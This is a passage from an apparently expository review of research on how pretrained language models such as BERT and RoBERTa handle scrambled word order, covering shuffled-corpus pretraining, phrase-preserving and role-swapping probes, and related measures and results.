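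RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT accepted more shuffles as the ratio rose, while acceptance stayed level or fell for the three older networks. Sinha's group took this as a sign that the transformers had learned some abstract syntax, but wanted further verification. The ratio counts words on both sides together, so it reflects whether "the" is near "river" but not which comes first. It also overlaps with BLEU-2, because a surviving word pair keeps at least one familiar neighbour. The group plotted the two measures separately, so it is unclear how much the parts of speech add beyond BLEU-2.

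### Local and global structure

Word pairs are a fairly coarse unit. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, went down to single characters and separated two kinds of damage. Their local measure, chrF-2, is the overlap in pairs of neighbouring characters, including spaces, and equals 1 for an intact text. Their global measure, the Index Displacement Count (IDC), is the average distance that a character moves, as a share of the text's length. For a text of k characters in which character j moves by d(j) places,

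IDC = (1 / k²) Σ d(j)

Reversing "abcd" moves the letters by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, a total of 8. Dividing by the square of the text's length gives an IDC of 8/16 = 0.5, the highest possible value. A random shuffle of a long text gives about 0.33.

| Operation | Result | Local structure kept (chrF-2) | Global displacement (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle whole words | scholar typesetting is The. | 0.92 | 0.29 |
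| Shuffle blocks of word pieces | is typeThe schosetting lar. | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Flip neighbouring characters | heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The team applied about 50 variants of these operations to the GLUE validation sets and tested models trained on intact text. The models included pretrained transformers, a transformer trained only on the task, and older recurrent and convolutional networks. Scores fell as chrF-2 fell, almost regardless of the operation, whereas IDC predicted them poorly. For example, shuffling all the word pieces lowered scores about as much as swapping 10% of characters with their neighbours. The two operations have similar chrF-2 values but very different IDC values.

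Character flips also break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, which might itself have hurt the models. Clouâtre's group checked this with models that read single characters and found roughly the same correlations. The untrained transformer was an exception, since its scores followed the damage to its vocabulary more closely than they followed chrF-2. Setting its position embeddings to zero changed its GLUE score by only about two points, so it had probably learned little about position from the task data.

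"Local" here mostly means the spelling of words. A word shuffle changes only the character pairs at word boundaries, so chrF-2 stays high for nearly every test described so far. It also stays high when two words swap roles. "The chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef" share 24 of their 25 character pairs, ignoring capitals, so their chrF-2 is 0.96, while the IDC is 0.25. On most GLUE tasks, chrF-2 correctly predicts that the swap will do little harm to a model's score, but it would predict the same for a task where the swap reverses the correct label.

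PAWS-X, the multilingual version of the word-swapping dataset PAWS, is such a task. In *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three multilingual models on English and tested them on scrambled text in other languages. Local damage was again the better predictor on seven of eight tasks, but on PAWS-X, scores fell whenever words moved far, even with the local structure mostly intact. The correlation with local damage was also weaker for languages written in Chinese characters. Scrambling letters can turn "water" into "rtawe", but the Chinese word for water is a single character, so reordering characters can't break it up.

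The study covers over 120 languages, but most of them appear in only one task, finding a sentence's translation by comparing vectors. The other seven tasks cover between 3 and 15 languages each, so the evidence about fine-tuned classifiers comes from far fewer languages.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

The pretrained models discussed so far had all learned from ordinary text, so they could have picked up word order there and relied on it later. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and a partly different team tried to remove that possibility. They pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, after shuffling each sentence once so that no word kept its original position. Other versions shuffled blocks of two, three or four words. The team then fine-tuned each model on unshuffled task data.

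They also trained several models for comparison. They trained one on ordinary text but without position embeddings, which makes it a bag-of-words model. For another, they joined sentences into stretches of up to 512 tokens and shuffled the words across each stretch. The table gives accuracy on the development sets.

| Pretraining | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
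| Ordinary text | 86.1 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 94.5 |
| Four-word blocks shuffled | 83.8 | 91.7 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| Single words shuffled | 82.6 | 89.1 | 68.5 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled across up to 512 tokens | 77.6 | 85.0 | 56.1 | 90.2 | 77.3 |
| Ordinary text, no position embeddings | 63.4 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 87.8 | 57.2 |
| No pretraining | 65.7 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 56.6 |

Shuffling single words lowered scores by an average of only 3.3 points over seven tasks (these five, SST-2 and MRPC). The average excludes CoLA, the grammar task, because it uses a different metric. CoLA results also varied too much to interpret, as the ordinary model scored 52 with a standard deviation of 21.

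The most surprising result is PAWS, where the label often depends on which words have traded places. The shuffled model scored 89.69, against 94.49 for the ordinary model and 57.22 for the one without position embeddings, which was barely better than a network with no pretraining. The shuffled model thus kept

(89.69 − 57.22) / (94.49 − 57.22) ≈ 87%

of the advantage that position embeddings gave the ordinary model.

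The average loss of 3.3 points is somewhat larger than it looks, because guessing already earns a third or half of the marks. The team defined a relative loss that allows for this:

relative loss = (ordinary score − shuffled score) / (ordinary score − guessing)

For RTE, dividing the loss by the margin over chance gives 5.14 / (73.62 − 50) ≈ 22%. The published value is 7%, close to the result of dividing by the full score of 73.62. The average loss over the seven tasks is about 9% of the margin over chance, which is still small for a model that has supposedly never seen normal word order.

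RoBERTa might have learned to undo the shuffle, because the team had used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length had their words rearranged in the same way. They pretrained another model with varying seeds. It scored nearly the same on most tasks and better on PAWS (91.99), so a fixed pattern of rearrangement cannot explain the results.

### Learning order during fine-tuning

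The tasks might not need word order, or the models might learn what they need from the ordered fine-tuning text. To compare these explanations, the team also shuffled the fine-tuning and test data, using 100 shuffles of each test example.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning text | Test text | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Shuffled | 68.1 | 62.2 |
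| Ordinary | Shuffled | Shuffled | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled | Ordinary | Ordinary | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Shuffled | Ordinary | Shuffled | 76.7 | 62.9 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Shuffled | 79.8 | 63.2 |

On PAWS, the model pretrained on shuffled text lost 27 points when the test sentences were shuffled, so the fine-tuned model relied heavily on word order. It must have learned most of that skill during fine-tuning. On MNLI, either model could reach about 80% from shuffled words alone, so most of the score there can be explained by the task not needing word order.

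The MNLI column also shows that a drop in accuracy after shuffling can overstate how much a task needs word order. The ordinary model fell from 86.1% to 68.1% on shuffled text, but it scored 80.0% on the same kind of input when fine-tuned on shuffled text. About 12 of the 18 points lost therefore came from unfamiliarity with scrambled text, and only about six from information that the shuffle destroyed. An unchanged answer can also understate how much a model uses word order.

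A model pretrained on shuffled text needs labelled data to learn word order during fine-tuning. To measure how efficiently each model learned, the team trained it on progressively larger samples, from 64 to 10,000 examples, and counted the bits needed to encode the labels of the next sample. The ordinary model consistently needed the fewest bits, and its advantage was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. Shuffled pretraining therefore hurts performance more than the final scores suggest when there are few labelled examples.

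### How order leaked into the shuffled corpus

The shuffled model did far better than the one without position embeddings, although its positions should have been meaningless. Ravishankar and colleagues investigated and found that the "shuffled" corpus still contained useful information about word order.

The main leak came from the timing of the shuffle. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and Sinha's team shuffled whole words before this step. Suppose that the tokenizer splits "scholar" into "scho" and "lar", and "typesetting" into "type" and "setting". The two procedures then give different results:

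| Procedure | Pieces that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | The · scho · lar · is · type · setting |
| Shuffle the words, then split them | scho · lar · type · setting · The · is |
| Split the words, then shuffle the pieces | setting · lar · The · type · is · scho |

Shuffling words keeps the pieces of each word together, so "lar" still directly follows "scho" in "scholar". A masked language model can use this to predict a hidden "lar", because the best clue is a "scho" in the position before it. To do so, the model has to learn which position embeddings belong to adjacent positions, which is just as useful for normal sentences.

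Short sentences add to the leak, since they often keep an original word pair by chance. Sinha's team reported an average BLEU-2 of 0.493 for the corpus with single words shuffled and 0.811 for the corpus shuffled in blocks of four. By the formula above, 0.493 would mean that about 24% of the word pairs survived, which chance would produce only in sentences of about four words. The score probably includes some smoothing, or is computed on something other than whole words, so it is a better guide to differences between corpora than to the number of surviving pairs.

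Ravishankar's group then trained much smaller RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences, shuffling the words either before or after splitting them into subwords, and compared the embeddings of different positions. Shuffling before the split produced clear patterns that depended on the distance between positions. Shuffling after it weakened the patterns but did not remove them, so there had to be another source of order.

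They traced the pattern in the position embeddings to sentence length. Different kinds of text have sentences of different lengths, so some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. Only long sentences have a thirtieth word, so words that are more common in long sentences are more likely to appear in that position. A model can learn this relation between words and positions even if the order within each sentence is random. They confirmed this with two artificial corpora. When they drew words at random from one overall frequency list, the position embeddings showed no pattern, but a pattern reappeared when they used separate lists for short and long sentences.

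The small models show that these leaks exist, but not how much they add to the full model's scores. Measuring that would require pretraining a full-size RoBERTa on text shuffled after the split, which Ravishankar's group did not do. The original runs each took up to 72 hours on 64 GPUs.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that position embeddings have to become useful in pretraining. They took the model pretrained without position embeddings, added new ones and fine-tuned it. Scores did not improve on four of the five tasks. MNLI improved slightly, but adding random noise had a similar effect, so the gain probably had nothing to do with position. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model such as the shuffled RoBERTa to use its existing position information on a new task, but it does not create that information in a model that lacks it. This may be why the shuffled model learned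 PAWS and the model without position embeddings did not.

### What the order probe recovers

Ravishankar's group also applied their probing classifier, which predicts which of two words came first, to each pretrained model's final vectors for unshuffled sentences. With 2,000 training examples, its accuracy was 81.5% for the ordinary RoBERTa, 66.0% for the shuffled one and 50.4% for the one without position embeddings. With 10,000 examples, accuracy rose to 71.8% for the shuffled model and hardly changed for the other two.

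They concluded that shuffled language models contain substantial information about the original word order. The probe did not test whether these models can restore a scrambled sentence, though the wording could suggest that they can. The probe's input was in the normal order, and the position embeddings encoded each word's position. A model only had to preserve part of that information through its 12 layers to succeed. The result shows that the shuffled RoBERTa did not learn to discard position, as it might have if position had been useless in pretraining. It does not show that the model can tell grammatical orders from ungrammatical ones.

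### Tasks where shuffled pretraining costs more

Ravishankar's group also questioned whether GLUE was a suitable test. They fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles like the one about Sid and Mark. WinoGrande's makers filtered out examples that a model could solve from superficial cues.

| Task | Ordinary | Single words shuffled | No position embeddings |
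|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause or effect of an event) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC (questions on a passage) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| WSC (pronoun puzzles) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD (fill a gap using a news text) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

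Shuffling lowered scores by less than two points on COPA and MultiRC, compared with an average of 3.3 points on GLUE. On the other tasks, which include ReCoRD and CommitmentBank (a small inference dataset), it lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points. Scores are F1 for MultiRC and ReCoRD, and accuracy for the rest.

The relative loss is especially large on WinoGrande, where shuffled pretraining removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing. Each puzzle has two candidate answers, so guessing scores 50%. The ordinary model scored 12.9 points above that, and the shuffled model 5.7. On WSC, the shuffled model did no better than the one without position embeddings.

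Ravishankar's group concluded that some tasks need more knowledge of word order than fine-tuning can teach. Their results are consistent with that, but too few fine-tuning examples could have the same effect, since ordinary pretraining helped most when labelled data was scarce. They did not vary the amount of fine-tuning data, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Their results do undermine the pretraining paper's broader claim that word order "does not matter during pre-training", though that paper itself limits the claim to cases where fine-tuning gives the model a chance to learn order.

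### Grammar in the shuffled model

Fine-tuning can hide what a model lacked beforehand, so it is useful to test the pretrained model alone. Sinha's team masked a verb in sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, then compared the probabilities the model gave to the verb's singular and plural forms. Singular and plural answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The ordinary RoBERTa gave the correct form the higher probability 91% of the time, the shuffled one 59%, and the one pretrained on shuffled four-word blocks 67%. After fine-tuning, the block model had scored within a quarter of a point of ordinary RoBERTa on PAWS, so success on a fine-tuned task is poor evidence that a model learned grammar in pretraining.

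Probing classifiers gave less clear results. The team trained them to recover dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, as "onion" depends on "chopped". A linear classifier found 66.5% of the links in newspaper text for ordinary RoBERTa and 57.2% for the shuffled model. But it also found 57.3% for a model pretrained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus. That model cannot have learned any grammar, so most of the 57% must come from what the classifier learned in its own training.

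Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, applied a stricter method, the structural probe, to the shuffled RoBERTa. The probe is a linear map fitted so that the squared distance between two words' vectors matches the number of links between them in the syntax tree. It then builds a tree by connecting the words with the shortest total distance. The probe recovered 81.5% of the links from BERT-base but at most 9.3% from any layer of the shuffled RoBERTa. In BERT, it recovered links between nearby words much better than links between distant ones, but in the shuffled model distance made almost no difference.

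The probe's 9.3% is about what randomly drawn trees would score. A tree over n words has n − 1 links out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a random tree contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 10% in a 20-word sentence.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Ravishankar's group that a linear formula could predict a word's position fairly well from the shuffled model's vectors, explaining 60% of the variation. If positions are that easy to recover, a structural probe could at least link neighbouring words, and many of the true links are between neighbours. Ravishankar's group also found that the shuffled model came closest to ordinary RoBERTa on those links. The methods may explain the difference, because a structural probe needs the information to appear as distances between vectors, but there could also be a problem with the probe or the text alignment. Vigneaux's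 group compared the shuffled model with BERT and four other models, none of them an ordinary RoBERTa trained on the same corpus. Until someone runs that comparison, the 9.3% is weak evidence that the shuffled model has no syntax.

### Local scrambling in people

People may also tolerate scrambling better when related words stay close together. Mollica and colleagues (2020) measured responses in the brain's language network while people processed scrambled sentences. According to Ravishankar and colleagues' summary, scrambled sentences produced a response comparable to that for normal sentences when related words stayed close. When related words were moved far apart, the response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words.

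Ravishankar's group compares the milder scramble to shuffling the corpus in four-word blocks, and the stronger one to shuffling single words. The parallel is suggestive, but RoBERTa did well on most GLUE tasks even after the stronger shuffle, whereas the human response collapsed under the stronger scramble. The brain measurements also show how strongly the network responds, not whether a reader recovered the original meaning. A reader could combine "chef", "chopped" and "onion" from a local scramble into a sensible event without noticing that the original sentence had the onion doing the chopping.

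## Probes that keep phrases intact

Sinha's team shuffled a corpus in four-word blocks, cutting after every fourth word whether or not a phrase ended there. A phrase-preserving probe cuts only at the edges of constituents and moves the pieces. We can learn little from this probe alone, because it also breaks fewer pairs of neighbouring words than a full shuffle. It needs a control, a second move of the same size that cuts through phrases. If the model reacts more strongly to the control, we can attribute the difference to how the words group rather than how far they moved.

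### Moves of equal size

The sentence "The chef chopped the onion very quickly today" contains the small phrases "the chef", "the onion" and "very quickly". The table shows two pairs of moves. One pair exchanges two-word spans, and the other exchanges single words.

| Words exchanged | Result | Words moved | Neighbouring pairs broken (of 7) | Phrases cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the onion" and "very quickly" | The chef chopped very quickly the onion today | 4, by two places | 3 | None |
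| "chopped the" and "onion very" | The chef onion very chopped the quickly today | 4, by two places | 3 | "the onion", "very quickly" |
| "the" and "onion" | The chef chopped onion the very quickly today | 2, by one place | 3 | None, though one is reversed |
| "onion" and "very" | The chef chopped the very onion quickly today | 2, by one place | 3 | "the onion", "very quickly" |

A measure that counts only moved words or separated neighbours gives both sentences in a pair the same value. If a model treats them differently, it must be responding to something else, most likely how the words are grouped.

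### Measuring distortion

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, ran both comparisons on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which linguists have marked the constituents. They worked mainly with BERT-base and repeated key tests on RoBERTa and three related models. They measured how much the models' internal vectors changed, because without fine-tuning the models had no task labels to compare.

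For each layer, they took the vectors of all the words in the intact sentence and in the rearranged one, and rescaled every dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then put the rearranged sentence's vectors back in the original order, so that "onion" is compared with "onion" wherever it had moved to. The distortion is the typical difference between the two sets of numbers:

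distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

Z holds the vectors of the intact sentence, Z̃ holds those of the rearranged one, and P⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. T is the number of words and d is the length of each vector, here 768. Two unrelated sets of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 would give about √2, because the variance of their difference is 2. A model without position embeddings would score exactly 0 for every rearrangement, since it returns the same vectors in a new order.

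### Phrase boundaries in BERT

Alleman's team began by shuffling n-grams, in blocks of one to seven words. Shuffling single words distorted BERT's vectors in the early layers, while shuffling longer blocks had little effect until the deeper ones. They concluded that deeper layers use longer stretches of context. Longer blocks should cause less distortion anyway, because they keep more neighbouring words together. Shuffling a 21-word sentence in seven-word blocks can break at most two pairs of neighbours, while shuffling its single words can break all twenty. The layer at which the distortion begins is therefore more informative than its size.

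These blocks ignore grammar. In one example, shuffling "The market 's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit" in three-word blocks separates "the" from "gloomy outlook" and "in" from "Detroit". The team therefore swapped pairs of whole phrases, and as a control swapped pairs of equally long spans that crossed phrase boundaries. Swapping whole phrases caused less distortion, even in the vectors of words that had not moved. The team do not mention matching the distance between the swapped spans, so this control is looser than the examples in the table.

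The adjacent-word test avoids that problem because every swap moves two words by one place. Alleman and colleagues counted the steps between the two words in the sentence's tree. "The" and "onion" are two steps apart, up to their shared noun phrase and down again. "Onion" and "very" are four steps apart, so swapping them breaks two boundaries, the end of one phrase and the start of the next. Distortion grew with this distance, and the effect was stronger in later layers. Untrained copies of the models showed the same distortion for every kind of move in every layer, so the pattern comes from training, not the architecture.

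Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together in text, and a model could respond to that without representing phrases. To check this, the team fitted a regression for each layer, relating distortion to whether a swap stayed inside a phrase. The coefficient was nearly 40 times as large in layer 12 as in layer 1. Controlling for how often the two words occur together reduced it by roughly a fifth to a third from layer 2 upwards, but it remained highly significant. Changes in the attention weights also explained only part of the effect of tree distance.

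The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the vectors of intact sentences and applied them to rearranged ones. When distortion was greater, the classifiers were clearly worse at recovering the whole syntax tree but only slightly worse at recognising parts of speech.

### Whole phrases in the wrong roles

These results are good evidence that BERT's vectors reflect grouping. They are much weaker evidence about meaning, because swapping whole phrases can change a sentence's meaning greatly or barely. "The chef chopped very quickly the onion today" is awkward but describes the same event. Swapping "the chef" and "the onion" also keeps every phrase whole, but it makes the onion do the chopping. Alleman's team chose the phrases at random, so their average can include both kinds of swap. The average distortion could therefore be low whether role reversals change the vectors a lot or hardly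 at all.

### Why distance does not predict the label

It is also a long way from a distance between vectors to a classifier's answer. A fine-tuned BERT with two labels computes a score for each from C, the vector at the classification token, and chooses the higher one. Its choice therefore depends only on the sign of

C · (w₁ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two rows of the classification layer. This is a single direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A rearrangement can move C a long way in the other 767 without changing the label, and a small movement in the right direction can flip it. Distortion treats all dimensions of all the words' vectors alike.

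The measured sensitivity to word order also depends on which vectors are compared. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* reports that, for T5 token embeddings, the averaged vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.90 to the original however finely the text was shuffled, while the similarity of the first token's vector collapsed.

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) finds that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers, where Alleman's team found the strongest response to phrase boundaries. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) finds that fine-tuning can weaken, strengthen or preserve syntactic information, depending on the task. A classifier fine-tuned for sentiment or paraphrase may therefore not keep the pretrained pattern.

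Better performance on a task does not guarantee better phrase representations. BERT learned to do well on PAWS, the dataset of word-swapped paraphrases, once its training data included PAWS examples. But *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) found that fine-tuning on PAWS or on sentiment produced little or only very localised improvement in how models represented phrase meaning. Its analysis suggests that the Quora part of PAWS contains spurious cues, which would let a model improve on the task without learning to combine words better.

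A stricter method changes the representation directly. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) does this to separate structure that a model encodes from structure that it uses. It edits a model's internal vector for the main verb, leaves the text unchanged, and finds that the measured distances for two pairs of words move in opposite directions. This is evidence that the structure has effects inside the network, although the outcome is still a distance and not an answer to a task.

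### English, Swedish and Russian

English has a fairly fixed word order, so it is worth asking whether the same moves do the same damage elsewhere. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, compared it with Swedish, whose order is also strict, and Russian, which allows all six orders of subject, verb and object. They built 10,000 pairs of intact and altered sentences for each of three operations in each language:

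| Operation | English example |
|---|---|
| Reorder the words inside one phrase | He did not go school to yesterday |
| Rotate whole parts of the sentence's tree | That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her |
| Shuffle all the words | Wanted London go she to to |

The team tested mBERT (a multilingual BERT) and the encoder of mBART, a model that learns to restore damaged text. They read a tree directly from each attention head, without training a probing classifier. They treated attention weights as the strengths of links between words, kept the tree with the highest total strength, and counted how many of its links matched the correct tree.

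Both models' trees changed little or not at all after the first two operations and much more after a full shuffle. For a Swedish sentence about mosses, one mBERT head scored 0.86 both before and after a phrase in it was reordered. In Russian, more heads were unaffected. The team suggest that Russian's flexible word order and more complex syntax play a part.

These results could mean that the models are sensitive to phrase and clause boundaries, or only to which words are next to each other, because the operations differ in how much of the word order they change. The first example changes the positions of two words. The second moves all ten words by five places but breaks only one of the nine adjacent pairs, while a full shuffle breaks nearly all of them. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a control that breaks equally few pairs, but inside phrases or clauses.

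The team also estimated the probability each model assigns to a sentence by hiding one word at a time and adding up the log-probabilities of the correct words. Reordering inside a phrase lowered this score least. Rotated sentences scored significantly lower, as fully shuffled ones did, although rotation had little effect on the tree measure.

Taktasheva and colleagues also replaced the position embeddings with zeros or random numbers, found only small effects on the trees, and concluded that the models barely use position to build them. The zero condition is weak evidence for this, because an encoder with no position signal gives each pair of words the same attention weight in any order. Its trees must therefore be equally good before and after a shuffle, whatever the normal encoder does with position.

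### Filling in hidden words after a scramble

A full scramble left mBERT and XLM-R almost unable to restore a hidden word. Feldman and colleagues also tried two partial scrambles on the same sentences. One shuffles the content words and leaves function words such as "the" in place. The other swaps each word that has dependents with one of its dependents, such as a noun with its article.

The table shows how many words each partial scramble moved and how much of the original accuracy each model lost.

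| Language | Content words shuffled: words moved | Loss, mBERT / XLM-R | Head–dependent swaps: words moved | Loss, mBERT / XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.3% | 47% / 42% | 33.9% | 46% / 50% |
| English | 16.0% | 44% / 45% | 45.5% | 73% / 74% |
| Spanish | 19.5% | 43% / 48% | 45.2% | 75% / 70% |
| Chinese | 27.2% | 50% / 54% | 47.8% | 70% / 66% |
| Russian | 26.8% | 57% / 50% | 57.0% | 77% / 73% |

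Shuffling that kept the function words in place cut English accuracy from 21.9% to 12.3% for mBERT and from 30.3% to 16.6% for XLM-R. Swapping heads and dependents cut it to 6.0% and 7.9%. Feldman's group took the larger loss as a sign that the order of heads and dependents matters a lot in English, and suggested that endings and function words slightly reduce the effect in German.

The number of words moved may offer a simpler explanation. In English, the swaps moved nearly three times as many words as the content-word shuffle but caused less than twice the loss. The swaps caused the least loss in German, where they also moved the fewest words. They also don't keep phrases whole, since exchanging "the" with "books" breaks a noun phrase. The group state that their manipulations are not matched in size and that their conclusions concern these particular scrambles. They suggest scrambling by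 constituents as a useful next step.

The group's caution that scrambling removes order and well-formedness together also applies to these results. In one of their examples, "the scientist [hidden] the books yesterday", the hidden word is "analyzed". After a full scramble the model sees "yesterday the the scientist books [hidden]", and "analyzed" is still scored as the correct answer for the final slot. A model that uses order well has little reason to put a verb there, so we should expect its near-zero score.

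This helps to explain the contrast with fine-tuned classifiers. Pham and colleagues found that classifiers kept about 83% of their correct predictions, on average, on the five GLUE tasks other than CoLA. Guessing would keep 50%, so they kept about two thirds of their margin over guessing. After a full scramble, mBERT kept only about 7% of its accuracy in English. Predicting an exact word depends on its position in a way that predicting a sentiment label does not. The experiments also used different models, and running both tests on a single model would show what these results do not, which is how it handles the same sentences before and after fine-tuning.

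### Reorderings that speakers actually use

English has some reorderings that are well-formed, keep the phrases whole and leave the roles alone. Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, study four of them. One is heavy noun-phrase shift, in which a long object moves to the end:

- I met the tall man selling water to marathon runners at the park.
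- I met at the park the tall man selling water to marathon runners.

Eleven of the thirteen words (85%) change position, close to the 90.6% that Feldman's full scramble moved in English. But the rearrangement separates only two of the twelve pairs of neighbouring words, and both sentences tell a reader the same thing. So the share of words that move is a poor measure of how much a rearrangement harms a sentence.

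The same move can still make a sentence bad. "I met at the park the man" keeps its phrases and roles but is barely acceptable English, because speakers prefer to put the longer phrase last. A paraphrase classifier should keep its label in both cases, but an acceptability classifier should change its label when the move makes the sentence bad.

To see whether language models share this preference, Tur and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the shifted sentence from that of the unshifted one, so a positive result means the model prefers the usual order. As the object grew longer, this preference weakened but did not quite reverse. In the dative alternation ("He sent her a gift" and "He sent a gift to her"), however, the models came to prefer the shifted form. The team also collected ratings from 126 native speakers on 500 sentence pairs. The rank correlation between models and people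 ranged from 0.26 to 0.65 for the dative and from 0.13 to 0.43 for moving a particle, as in "looked up her question" and "looked her question up".

All of these models generate text from left to right, but Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020) also tested a masked model, BERT, in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*. They took 2,206 datives from recorded telephone conversations, built the alternative form of each, and used the models' probabilities to predict which one the speaker had used. BERT was right 91.3% of the time, against 93.5% for GPT-2 and 80.1% for a model that counts five-word sequences. People rate the double-object form highest when the recipient is a pronoun, as in "gave him a book", and BERT was the only model that did not.

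The dative is not a pure shuffle, because the second form adds "to" and slightly changes the meaning. *semantic-features* (2025) compared 450 pairs of datives whose recipients, such as "London", could name a person or a place. In most layers of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the recipient's vector looked more like that of a living being in the double-object form and more like that of a place after "to". A small change in the vectors can therefore correctly reflect a small change in meaning.

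These experiments avoid ill-formed input, but they measure which wording a model scores as more natural. A model's scores could match people's preferences even if the model doesn't represent that both sentences have the same giver and recipient. None of the three studies gave the pairs to a fine-tuned classifier, where a changed paraphrase label would clearly be a mistake.

### Training on shuffles that keep noun phrases whole

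Researchers can also keep phrases intact when they shuffle training data. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, trained a small RoBERTa and a small GPT-2 from scratch on about three million sentences of speech addressed to children. They shuffled individual words in one version of the corpus, and in another they moved each simple noun phrase, such as "your supper", as a unit. They then tested the models on ordinary sentences. For RoBERTa, they hid a verb or a noun and checked whether the model's top prediction was correct.

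They expected that keeping noun phrases whole would help with verbs, since the number of noun phrases around a verb is a clue to its meaning, but accuracy on verbs was similar in both versions. Accuracy on nouns was higher when the phrases stayed whole, which makes sense because "your" helps to predict "supper".

The comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Zhu and colleagues point out that longer noun phrases may be rare in speech to children, so the two corpora may hardly differ. They also did not test a version that kept equally long non-phrase blocks intact, so the gain on nouns could come from keeping any neighbouring words together.

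*Anything Goes?* (2025) instead reordered the words inside noun phrases. Models trained on two orders that no known language uses generalised worse than models trained on attested orders, although they predicted text about equally well.

An example helps explain Zhu's result on verbs. Shuffling can turn "The chef chopped the red onion" into "the red onion chopped the chef" or "chopped the chef the red onion", both of which keep the noun phrases intact. A model can learn from such text that "red" belongs with "onion", but not which side of the verb "the chef" should be on.

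## Probes that swap who did what to whom

A role-swapping probe exchanges the participants of an event, turning "the chef chopped the onion" into "the onion chopped the chef". The two sentences contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model must treat them alike. Both are grammatical, so a model can't tell them apart by detecting that one is ungrammatical. They describe different events, so in a task about meaning the researcher usually knows whether the answer should change. A full shuffle rarely has all three properties.

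Probes that swap who did what to whom have given results that look contradictory. Pretrained BERT distinguishes the original sentence from the swapped one well, but BERT fine-tuned for natural language inference often treats them as equivalent.

### Subjects and objects inside pretrained BERT

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell from BERT's vector for a noun if the noun is the subject or the object of its clause. They ran BERT-base on sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the grammatical relations. For each layer, they trained a small probing classifier with 64 hidden units to distinguish the vectors of 864 subject nouns from those of 864 object nouns. They trained one more classifier on BERT's word embeddings before the model adds position information.

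That extra classifier sees no context, so it guesses the same role for every occurrence of a word. The researchers call a noun typical if its real role matches that guess, and atypical if it doesn't. Their shorter paper, *When classifying arguments, BERT doesn't care about word order*, contrasts "The man held the umbrella" with "The umbrella protected the man". In the second sentence, both nouns have the less expected role.

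The classifiers were accurate at every layer for typical nouns. For atypical nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the actual role became readable gradually over the first half of the network. Most nouns in ordinary text are typical, so average accuracy over all nouns would be high at every layer and would hide this change.

Other words in an atypical sentence can still reveal the roles, as "protected" does for the umbrella, so the researchers swapped subjects and objects. They chose verbs whose subject and object were both full nouns. The nouns had to be both singular or both plural, so that verb agreement gave no clue, and neither could belong to a compound or a full name. The researchers then applied the classifiers already trained on ordinary sentences to the original and swapped versions. In the higher layers, the classifiers labelled most nouns correctly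 in both versions. Each noun appears once as subject and once as object among the same words, so only word order can explain the change in its label.

Many of the swapped sentences are strange, such as "A hand raises her girl", because the program moved the nouns and left their modifiers behind. Another, "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy", means almost the same as the original. These problems matter less here than in a paraphrase test, because the correct label is the grammatical role, and "hand" is the subject of its sentence however odd the event.

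English subjects tend to come early, so the classifiers might have relied on a noun's rough position in the sentence. To check this, the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new classifiers on them. Accuracy stayed high for typical nouns but fell to about chance for atypical ones, so rough position is evidently not enough to classify atypical nouns.

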